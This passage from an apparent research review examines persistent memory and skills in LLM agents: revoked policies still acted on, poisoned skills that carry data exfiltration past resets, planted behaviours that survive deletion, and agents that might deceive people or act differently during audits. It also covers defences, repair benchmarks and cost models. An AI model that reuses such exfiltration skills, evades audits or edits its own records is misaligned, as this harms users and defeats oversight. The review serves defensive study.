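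Expiry dates work only if the memory search applies them. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) gave memory systems an old company policy and its replacement, then asked agents to make a decision. Two systems marked the old policy as no longer valid but still returned it, and ranked it above the new one every time. In 43.1% of 1,620 trials, agents then took the action that only the old policy allowed.

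Telling the model to disregard outdated facts lowered this rate only to 37.2%, because the text did not show which policy was outdated. Excluding marked entries from the search results lowered it to zero. mem0, one of the two systems, normally excludes them, but the researchers had turned that filter off.

A filter also cannot remove what the system never marked. When Shen and colleagues announced the policy change in ordinary prose, three of the five systems recorded it in none of nine scenarios.

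Deleting a memory can leave copies behind. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) found that mem0's delete operation writes the deleted text into a separate history database. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) notes that traces of a deleted record can also remain in summaries, graphs of related facts and fine-tuned weights, which are especially hard to correct.

Skills can carry harm past a reset too. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, cleared everything between tasks except the skill library. In one example, a user asks an agent to write a script that sends a project's private settings to an outside address, and save it as the standard procedure. Much later, a user asks only for the project's standard scripts, and the agent sends the settings again.

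The researchers tested 21 combinations of agent and skill-learning method, all using the model MiniMax-M2.7. All 21 wrote unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in a new session with harmless requests. When they replaced the malicious practice tasks with harmless ones, average harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%, so most of the harm came from the malicious tasks. *SkillJack* (2026) similarly found that 80% of planted behaviours survived deletion of the records that had produced them.

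A full checkpoint can restore notes and skills together, but it must be older than the fault, and the agent loses everything useful it has learned since. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) lists how to keep those lessons as an open question. Restoring a checkpoint also cannot recall an email the agent has already sent.

### A model of a leaky reset

After a reset, an agent can relearn its old habits from codebases, documents and users. A simple model with purely illustrative numbers shows how much this could matter.

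Suppose an agent's behaviour drifts by one unit per session, and the developer resets its memory every 20 sessions. If nothing leaks back, drift peaks at 20 and returns to zero. If a fraction f of the drift returns after each reset, then

next peak = 20 + f × previous peak.

The peak stops rising when it equals the previous one, which gives

peak = 20 / (1 − f).

| Share of drift that returns | Drift just before a reset | Drift just after a reset |
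|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 0 |
| 10% | about 22 | about 2 |
| 50% | 40 | 20 |
| 90% | 200 | 180 |

With 90% leakage, the first three peaks are 20, 38 and about 54, and the tenth is still only about 130. A trial that covers just a few resets would therefore greatly underestimate the eventual drift. If all the drift returns after each reset, the peaks have no upper limit.

Halving the time between resets would lower the final peak from 200 to 100. Reducing leakage from 90% to 80% would have the same effect without making the agent forget more often. How often to reset also depends on how much performance the agent loses at each reset.

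The model assumes drift is steady, which may be wrong. In two combinations that Mao and colleagues studied more closely, the first three malicious tasks raised harm in the new session from 16.0% to 35.3%. Six more raised it only to 41.3%. If most of the damage happens this early, a reset after 20 sessions comes too late to prevent much of it. Drift could also reinforce itself. If it doubles between resets, resets reduce it over time only if less than half of it returns after each one.

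A single number also combines different kinds of change. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes stored facts that become less accurate, procedures that get worse, and goals that shift away from the original instructions. After a reset, an agent might relearn a bad procedure from its codebase more easily than a false fact about a user. Developers could estimate this leakage by resetting two copies of an agent, giving one its old project and the other an equivalent clean project, and comparing their behaviour.

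### Could removal favour the notes that survive it?

Müller and colleagues compared imperfect control of AI to antibiotics, which favour resistant bacteria. *Understanding and translating evolutionary adaptations in animals exposed to contaminated diets* states more generally that any treatment that affects a pathogen's survival also exerts selection on it. By analogy, repeatedly removing most of the harmful notes from an agent's memory might leave it full of notes that are hard to remove.

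Repeated removal can select for harmful stored notes that survive it only if notes differ in how well they survive and new copies keep whatever feature helped the original survive. The survivors must also multiply fast enough between removals to replace the notes that were lost. They must still be able to do harm, since a note vague enough to pass a filter may be too vague to affect an agent.

In the earlier example, each review removed 60% of blatant harmful notes and 20% of subtle ones. Suppose agents also make one new copy for every two notes left after each review. For each type, the number of notes after a round is multiplied by

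(share that survives) × 1.5.

This gives 0.6 for blatant notes and 1.2 for subtle ones, so the subtle notes spread while the blatant ones disappear. If agents made only one new copy for every five survivors, the figure for subtle notes would be 0.96, and they would disappear too.

What helps a note survive depends on how developers remove notes. A note is more likely to pass a content filter if its wording looks harmless, and to outlast an expiry date if agents rewrite it in time. Wiping the whole store deletes every note in it, so only text with copies elsewhere survives.

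According to *Coexist or eliminate?*, using antibodies to block bacteria's harmful functions puts less pressure on them to become resistant than killing them does, although bacteria can evade antibodies too. The equivalent for memory might be to let agents read a suspicious note but not treat it as authorisation for any action. This could reduce the advantage of disguised notes, but agents could still copy the suspicious note.

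Mao and colleagues' results are weak evidence on whether resistance happens. They tested a screening method called SafeEvolve and had a model rate the unsafe skills that agents still wrote, on scales from 1 to 5. Compared with unsafe skills written without screening, these applied more broadly (3.36 against 3.08) but looked less legitimate (3.49 against 3.94). If the resistance argument were right, they should have looked more legitimate. However, the agents updated their skills only six times, and SafeEvolve edits skills as well as retiring them, so the results are little evidence about long-term evolution.

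A better test would start with identical memory stores, filter harmful notes from some, and delete the same number of notes at random from others. If resistance evolves, the filter should eventually catch a smaller share of the harmful notes in the filtered stores than in the others.

### A record that people can read

Memory can also make an agent safer, because people can use it to find out what the agent did. In *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, DeChant (2025) argues that an agent's memory of events it took part in could help people monitor the agent, explain its actions and control what it does next.

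The same records could help an agent deceive people over a long period by letting it keep track of what it had done and what it had told them. An agent might also work out when safety audits happen and behave differently during them. DeChant proposes four principles to gain the benefits while limiting these risks.

1. People can interpret the memories, either directly or through accurate summaries and answers to questions.
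2. Users can add and delete memories.
3. Users can separate the memories from the rest of the system.
4. The agent cannot edit its memories after creating them.

The third principle favours text files over weight updates, because a user can remove a file cleanly. It also gives people control over whether an agent sees its own history, which may exist only in its memory. They have less control over public information, because an agent with internet access can look most of it up.

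The fourth principle, that agents should not edit their own memories, conflicts with many current memory systems, which let agents revise their notes. DeChant's reason for the principle is that an agent judged by its own records could improve its score by changing the records instead of its behaviour.

Developers can reset an agent's memory and still keep a record for people. They could store a log that investigators can read but the agent cannot, then delete the agent's notes. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recommends isolating a suspicious memory and recording where it came from before deleting it, so that the repair does not destroy the evidence.

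However, reading notes is not enough to predict what an agent will do with them. Liang and colleagues had a model compare 599 notes with the user instructions behind them. It rated 93% as broader than the instruction, but these ratings did not consistently predict unsafe actions. Unsafe actions also rose to between 10% and 60% when agents received the exact transcript of the earlier session, which could not have broadened the instruction.

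Automatic warnings may have a similar weakness. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a proposal from the security company Forcepoint to label each memory with its source and a risk score. Phrases such as "from now on" would raise the score, and the system would ask the user about memories that contradict existing ones. The article reports no test of the proposal. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, 69% to 94% of the notes from harmless chores stated a standing rule, so a score that rises with such language could flag many ordinary notes.

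### Lineage records and the five-property assessment

Rana and Singh published their five-property test as a letter in July 2026. They want regulators to ask whether a system could become a lineage, in addition to considering its capabilities and intended use, as most current rules do. The five properties show how much removing memory would change.

| Property | What an assessor would look for | Effect of removing memory |
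|---|---|---|
| Replication | The system can start new instances by itself | None |
| Inheritance | Prompts, memories, adapters, tools or code persist | Removes one route |
| Variation | The system can rewrite, fine-tune, merge or create these | Removes changes to notes |
| Selection | Rewards, tests, user engagement or the market favour some versions | Leaves these pressures in place |
| Access to the outside world | The system can use browsers, cloud computers or robots | None |

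Rana and Singh also propose conditions for release. An agent could not acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision. Developers would sign each version so they could revoke it later, log risky actions independently, and test in advance that the agent accepts shutdown.

The letter presents no data and does not specify how much inheritance or selection is too much. Regulators would still have to decide which combinations of properties justify the extra controls.

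The lineage records that Rana and Singh want developers to keep would also cover deployment settings and the models that assign rewards. *Forget the Lineage* shows how such a record can work for memory. The researchers added about 140 lines of code to mem0 to save each incoming message as a source. Whenever the model writes a new memory, the software lists everything the model could see at the time as that memory's parents. When a user asks the system to forget a message, the software deletes all the message's descendants, then has the model write new summaries from what remains.

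This method can delete memories that did not use the message, because it cannot tell which parents influenced the model. The loss depends on how much text the model summarises at once. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test in which forgetting 1% of conversation turns erased 73.0% of the derived memories when the model had summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it had summarised four turns at a time. Before the system wrote replacements, its score on questions about the conversations fell from 27.8 to 13.8 with whole-session summaries and from 31.8 to 30.7 with four-turn summaries. Developers can therefore make memory easier to repair by having the model summarise fewer turns at a time.

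*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends recording why someone deleted a memory, which later claims and actions the memory affected, and what they did to recover. Some systems also use lineage to prevent harm. *When Evidence Changes* (2026) describes MemTX, which blocks irreversible actions while a new memory is unconfirmed and repairs the records based on a memory that turns out to be wrong.

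### Defences that researchers have tested

Chen and colleagues' survey covers 683 papers on agents that change themselves. Three of the defences it reviews produced large improvements in tests.

| Defence | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Authority labels | Record what a memory's source had permission to authorise | Unauthorised actions fell from 16.9% to 0.0% |
| MAPLE-Guard | Checks memories when agents write, retrieve or share them | Attack success fell from 38.2% to 0.9% in one test and from 34.7% to 0.2% in another |
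| Source-diversity check | Rejects a new skill if its evidence comes from one cluster of sources | Poisoned skills accepted fell from 25 of 25 to 0 of 25 |

The labels did not reduce the agent's success rate on authorised tasks, which stayed at about 40%. But the test followed each memory only from when it was written to one later action. The source-diversity check is easier to defeat, because attackers could pose as several independent contributors.

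SafeEvolve checks skills twice. When an agent writes a skill, one model marks the unsafe parts and another deletes or narrows them without adding text. When agents later use skills, the system favours useful, low-risk ones and retires those that repeatedly lead to harm. Mao and colleagues compared SafeEvolve with other methods on the assistant OpenClaw. A variant, SafeEvolve-UP, is designed to preserve more useful steps.

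| Method | Harm in the new session | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No screening | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Screening for usefulness only | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| SecureClaw, a set of security rules | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 5.3% | 52.0% |

SafeEvolve had the lowest rate of harm, but it beat SecureClaw by only one task out of 150, and SecureClaw completed far more of the harmless work. SafeEvolve had a clearer advantage in keeping agents from retrieving unsafe skills, which happened in 8.7% of tasks, compared with 24.7% under SecureClaw. Screening for usefulness alone prevented more than half the harm and improved performance, so some unsafe skills were probably just poor skills.

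There is less evidence on repairing a memory after harmful entries get in. *memorywire* (2026) introduces PurgeBench, a test that plants 30 harmful entries in a memory store. A repair scores well if it removes them, keeps useful memories and stops the harmful entries from returning. Tracing entries to their source worked best, while software that looked for suspicious content scored only 0.036, barely better than doing nothing. Wiping the store scores zero by design because it keeps nothing useful, so PurgeBench cannot show when a full reset would be worth the loss.

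*Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of 435 works on agents with persistent memory offered any way to roll back changes, and none reported how well recovery worked or what resources it required. Chen and colleagues found few tests of whether a repair lasts once the agent starts learning again. Researchers could test this by repairing an agent's memory store, letting the agent work in its usual environment for many sessions, and checking how much of the old behaviour returns.

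## What an agent loses without memory

Limiting an agent's memory also removes whatever that memory contributed to its work. Researchers measure this contribution by giving the same model the same tasks with and without memory. The results vary widely with the kind of work, and agents sometimes do better when they keep less in memory.

### Learning from earlier tasks

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested a memory made of short lessons. After each task, the model judges whether it succeeded, without seeing the correct answer, and writes down what to repeat or avoid. Before a new task, the harness finds the most similar earlier task and adds its lessons to the agent's instructions.

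On 684 web-browsing tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 48.8% of the time with this memory and 40.5% without it. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 7.2 points, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 4.6 points. In one task, the agent had to find the date of a customer's first purchase. Without memory, it looked only at recent orders and gave the wrong date. With memory, it followed an earlier lesson and opened the full order history.

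The memory raised total token use by only 4.3%, to about 53,100 tokens per task. Judging attempts and writing lessons took about 3,700 tokens, but the agent saved about 1,500 by finishing in fewer steps.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemRL*, add a score for how useful each memory has been. Each time the agent uses a memory, the score moves towards the result of the task:

new score = old score + α × (result − old score).

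If α is 0.2, for example, a memory's score of 0.5 rises to 0.6 after a success (a result of 1) and falls to 0.4 after a failure (0). The harness first finds memories of similar tasks, then ranks them by similarity and score. The researchers froze the memory after training and tested it on new tasks to see whether the lessons carried over. The table combines their results with two from ReasoningBank.

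| Work | Model | Without memory | With memory | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks in a text-based game | GPT-5-mini | 83.6% | 97.9% | 14.3 |
| Database tasks | GPT-4o-mini | 84.1% | 94.2% | 10.1 |
| Web browsing | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 48.8% | 8.3 |
| Operating-system tasks | GPT-4o-mini | 67.3% | 74.6% | 7.3 |
| Fixing software bugs | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.0% | 57.4% | 3.4 |
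| Writing code | GPT-4o | 48.5% | 50.8% | 2.3 |

The models and memory systems differ, so the exact order means little, but memory seems to help most when new tasks repeat the routines of old ones, as household tasks do. Voyager's skill library likewise helped most late in the game, when tasks built on earlier work. A plain search over past records, without usefulness scores, achieved most of the household gain, reaching 95.0%, but slightly lowered the score for writing code.

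MemRL also raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on Humanity's Last Exam from 35.7% to 57.0%, but the higher score came on the tenth pass through the same questions, with feedback after each attempt. A version that could use only its earlier attempts at the same question solved about as many questions at least once (61.0%, against 60.6% for the full system). The agent benefited from retrying the same questions, and lessons from other questions added nothing.

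*MemoryBench* (Ai, Tang and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of work, with legal, academic, everyday and other tasks from 11 datasets. Memory systems, mainly using the small model Qwen3-8B, received simulated user feedback on these tasks. They mostly beat the same model without memory, but on tasks with a short request and a long answer, the model without memory beat them all.

Ai and colleagues tested three advanced memory systems, and none consistently beat a plain search over the saved text. One of them, MemoryOS, usually took more than 17 seconds per case to store what it had received. The team thinks these systems do poorly because they treat feedback on past work as one more set of facts. A developer who gives up an elaborate memory system may therefore lose little, provided the agent can still search its old records.

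### Skills from experts and from agents

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much skills help agents on 87 professional tasks, most of which would take a specialist more than an hour. It tested 18 combinations of model and harness, with three attempts at each task. Skills that people had selected and reviewed raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The gain ranged from 4.1 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 25.7 for GLM 5.1.

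Natural science gained 28.8 points, software engineering 11.6 and mathematics 9.7. This is likely because models already know the usual methods in programming and mathematics but not the conventions of narrower fields. In one task, agents had to find river stations at risk of flooding. Without a skill, they improvised their statistics and succeeded 1.9% of the time, compared with 68.5% when they had a skill that named the US Geological Survey's standard method.

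Token use rose by roughly 20% on average, from 2.25 million to 2.69 million per task, but it fell for 7 of the 18 combinations. In the OpenHands harness, skills cut the cost of a task with Claude Opus 4.8 from $22.70 to $14.02 but raised it with Gemini 3.1 Pro from $0.84 to $1.88.

These gains are probably larger than most users would see. The researchers chose high-quality skills and rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. They also did not compare the skills with irrelevant text of the same length. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found that performance dropped substantially when agents had to pick the right skills from among distracting ones.

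A stateless deployment can have these skills too, because a developer can include the same reviewed skills in every session without letting any session pass something to the next. The 16.6-point gain therefore measures the value of good instructions, and a deployment can keep all of it without inheritance between sessions.

Skills that agents write for themselves are a better measure of that cost. Li and colleagues had one session write skills for a task without solving it, then gave only those skills to a fresh session. All three combinations they tested did worse than with no skills at all:

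| Model and harness | No skills | Skills written by the agent | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Bad advice was only one of the problems with the new skills. In 10 of 12 examined attempts with Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened them. In Claude Code, writing the skills sometimes took effort away from the task. Agents that did read the skills could inherit mistakes presented as fact. One skill stated firmly that a 3D scan used millimetres, and both later attempts reported a mass that was wrong by a factor of 1,000. The benchmark's test later accepted millimetres as well, which weakens this example.

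*SoK* (2026) reports that self-written skills lowered scores by only 1.3 points on an earlier version of the benchmark. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) found that tasks had since been added, removed or altered, and warns against comparing scores across versions. The smaller loss on the earlier version therefore does not show that agents have become worse at writing skills.

Tang and colleagues got the opposite result with WikiSkill. Skills that Gemini-3.5-Flash developed for itself raised its average score across five sets of tasks from 49.5% to 68.1%. Their agents had the advantages of practice, tested edits and skills that were always in view. Agents can evidently write useful skills if they have relevant experience and a reliable test.

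A developer could carry out that practice before release and then freeze the skills, which would keep the deployment stateless. But the agent could not then learn things from use, such as the quirks of one company's software or one user's preferences.

### When agents do better with less

In tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash on 187 shopping tasks, Ouyang and colleagues found that ReasoningBank worked better when the harness retrieved lessons from fewer past tasks.

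| Past tasks retrieved | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 39.0% |
| 1 | 49.7% |
| 2 | 46.0% |
| 3 | 45.5% |
| 4 | 44.4% |

The drop from one to four is only ten tasks, so some of it could be chance. But SkillsBench shows a similar pattern. Tasks that came with one to three skills gained 18 to 19 points, and those with four or more gained 10.1. The five tasks with the longest skill documents gained only 0.7 points.

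In SkillsBench, agents did worse on 13 of the 87 tasks with curated skills than without them. Some skills prescribed a complicated procedure where a simple one would have worked, and others replaced a better method that the model would have chosen on its own. The losses were small, at most 7.4 points.

Old memories also cause problems when circumstances change, as with the agents that kept following a revoked company policy. Xiong and colleagues describe one form of this problem, "misaligned experience replay", in which an agent reuses a past record that does not suit the new task. Their remedy is to save and delete records selectively. Across their three agents, this performed on average 10 percentage points better than simpler memory policies, and it also helped when the mix of tasks changed over time.

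Deleting wrong, outdated or irrelevant records can therefore improve both performance and safety, and developers would have reason to do it even if they weren't concerned about inheritance.

The overlap is incomplete, though, because these methods delete what lowers the score. The customer service agent's record of an unreasonable refund had earned a high rating. MemRL's formula would raise such a record's score, so the harness would retrieve it more often. A safety rule that matters once a year has the reverse problem, since it may look useless the rest of the time. Developers still need to remove some memories that raise the score and protect others that do not.

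### How often should a developer reset?

For memories that are both useful and risky, a simple model shows how the costs balance. Suppose that rebuilding useful memory after a reset costs K in lost performance, and that the expected harm per session rises by h with each session since the last reset. If the developer resets every T sessions, the harm climbs from zero to about hT and averages hT/2. Spreading K over T sessions gives

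average cost per session = K/T + hT/2.

Frequent resets make the first term large, and rare ones make the second large. The total is lowest when the two are equal, at

T = √(2K/h).

With the invented values K = 8 and h = 0.04, this is √400, or 20 sessions.

| Sessions between resets | Rebuilding | Harm | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
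| 40 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 80 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

Resetting twice or half as often as is optimal raises the loss by only 25%, so a developer does not need precise estimates. The lowest possible loss is √(2Kh), here 0.8 per session. If a fully built memory is worth less than that per session, the agent should stay stateless. This could easily be the case for an agent that writes long answers to unrelated requests, but is less likely for one that does similar household tasks every day.

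Among other simplifications, the model assumes that a reset removes all the harm, although some may return through codebases and documents. It also assumes that harm grows steadily and that every reset has the same downside, whereas a reset at the end of a project may have almost none.

The formula's most serious omission is rare, severe harm. Suppose each session since the last reset also adds one in a million to the chance of a disaster. If the disaster does harm equal to 100,000 in the same units, h rises by 0.1 and the best interval falls from 20 sessions to about 11. If the harm is 10 million, h rises by 10 and the best interval is close to one session. Yet with resets every 20 sessions, the average chance of disaster is about one in 100,000 per session, so a trial of 10,000 sessions would have about a 90% chance of including no disasters.

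The best reset interval can therefore depend mostly on a risk that ordinary testing cannot measure. Some losses are also irreversible, and a low average does not help the people who suffer them. For agents that could cause such losses, a fixed limit on what memory can authorise makes more sense than a reset interval based on average loss.

### Can one developer stay stateless alone?

Memory can substitute for a larger model. In the web-browsing tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash with memory did slightly better than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro without it (48.8% against 46.7%). In the tests by Tang and colleagues, Qwen-3.5-9B averaged 47.4% with its own skills, while Qwen-3.6-27B, with three times as many weights, averaged 39.4% without any. On work like this, a company that did not let its agents learn would need a considerably better model to keep up with competitors.

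Demand for reusable skills has also grown fast. Li and colleagues counted about 2 million skills in public collections in spring 2026, compared with 37,000 in a January snapshot. Some skills may appear in more than one collection, so the number of distinct skills is probably lower.

With personal assistants, continuity is part of the product. Anthropic, for example, announced that Claude's memory "works everywhere". A user who has spent months explaining their work and family to one assistant has a reason not to switch to another that forgets everything between sessions. Tests that count completed tasks do not measure the value of this continuity, so they may understate the commercial cost of having no memory.

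A company can keep its own product stateless, but it has less control over what others build. Other developers can add memory to agents they build on a stateless interface, and people can keep a file of notes and paste it into each new chat. If a company removed memory from its own assistant, some users would move to outside tools whose notes the company could neither inspect nor reset.

Competition could also lead companies to reset too rarely. Suppose three quarters of the harm falls on people other than the company and its customers. If the company counts only the other quarter, it will act as if h were 0.01 and reset every 40 sessions instead of every 20. Society's average loss per session then rises from 0.8 to 1.0. Legal liability could correct this by making the company pay for the rest of the harm, and a common standard could stop rivals from gaining by resetting less often.

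A developer that keeps its agents stateless while competitors' agents have memory may lose few customers if its agents handle unrelated requests with a fixed set of expert skills. It would lose many more if they are personal assistants or coding agents that work on one project for months.

### Keeping skills and dropping notes

Several designs keep part of the benefit.

| Design | What later sessions receive | What the agent loses | Main remaining risk |
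|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed skills | Skills that people approved before release | Everything it could learn in use | Flaws in those skills |
| Tested skills without notes | Skills that raised scores in tests | Personal details and one-off lessons | Harm that the tests do not measure |
| Shared skills with separate notes | Skills from all work, notes only from the same user or project | Facts learned elsewhere | Harmful notes within one project |
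| All notes with selective deletion | Notes that have proved useful | Rarely used lessons | Harmful notes that earn good scores |

WikiSkill provides some evidence for the second design. Tang and colleagues tested its skill writer with and without notes on past practice, using Gemini-3.5-Flash on four sets of tasks. Final performance averaged 63.7% with the notes and 48.7% without them.

The average fell to 60.9% when the agent doing the practice tasks could also read the notes. The researchers suspect that it solved some tasks directly from the notes, so its attempts revealed less about what the skills lacked. The best results therefore came when the working agent never saw the notes. A developer could keep the notes where reviewers can read them and give working agents only the finished skills.

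This requires practice tasks with known answers. WikiSkill tests only whether a skill is useful. Reviewers would also need to test for harm, because unsafe skills can survive a reset that clears everything else.

*MemSkill* (Zhang, Long and colleagues, 2026) divides memory in a way that suits the third design, with separate notes for each long conversation and one set of note-taking skills shared by all of them. The shared set starts with four basic skills: insert, update, delete and skip. During training, a model periodically studies the cases that the memory handled worst and makes at most three edits to the skills. The system restores an earlier set if performance drops.

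A developer could delete all the notes from such a system and keep its improved way of taking them. But the model that edits the skills reads questions and notes from failed cases, so a personal detail could end up in a skill that every conversation shares. A reviewer should check for this before the skill spreads.

Keeping reviewed skills also reduces what the agent loses in a reset. If it lowers K from 8 to 2 in the earlier example, the best interval between resets falls from 20 sessions to 10, and the average loss falls from 0.8 to 0.4. This assumes that the harm comes from the notes, since a bad skill kept through a reset would continue to do harm.

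Shared skills cannot replace knowledge about a particular user. An assistant that books travel, for example, needs to know that its user is allergic to nuts and dislikes early flights. One solution is a short profile that the user writes and the agent can read but not change. The user would have to keep it up to date. But each session would start with the facts the user chose, and nothing an earlier session wrote would carry over.
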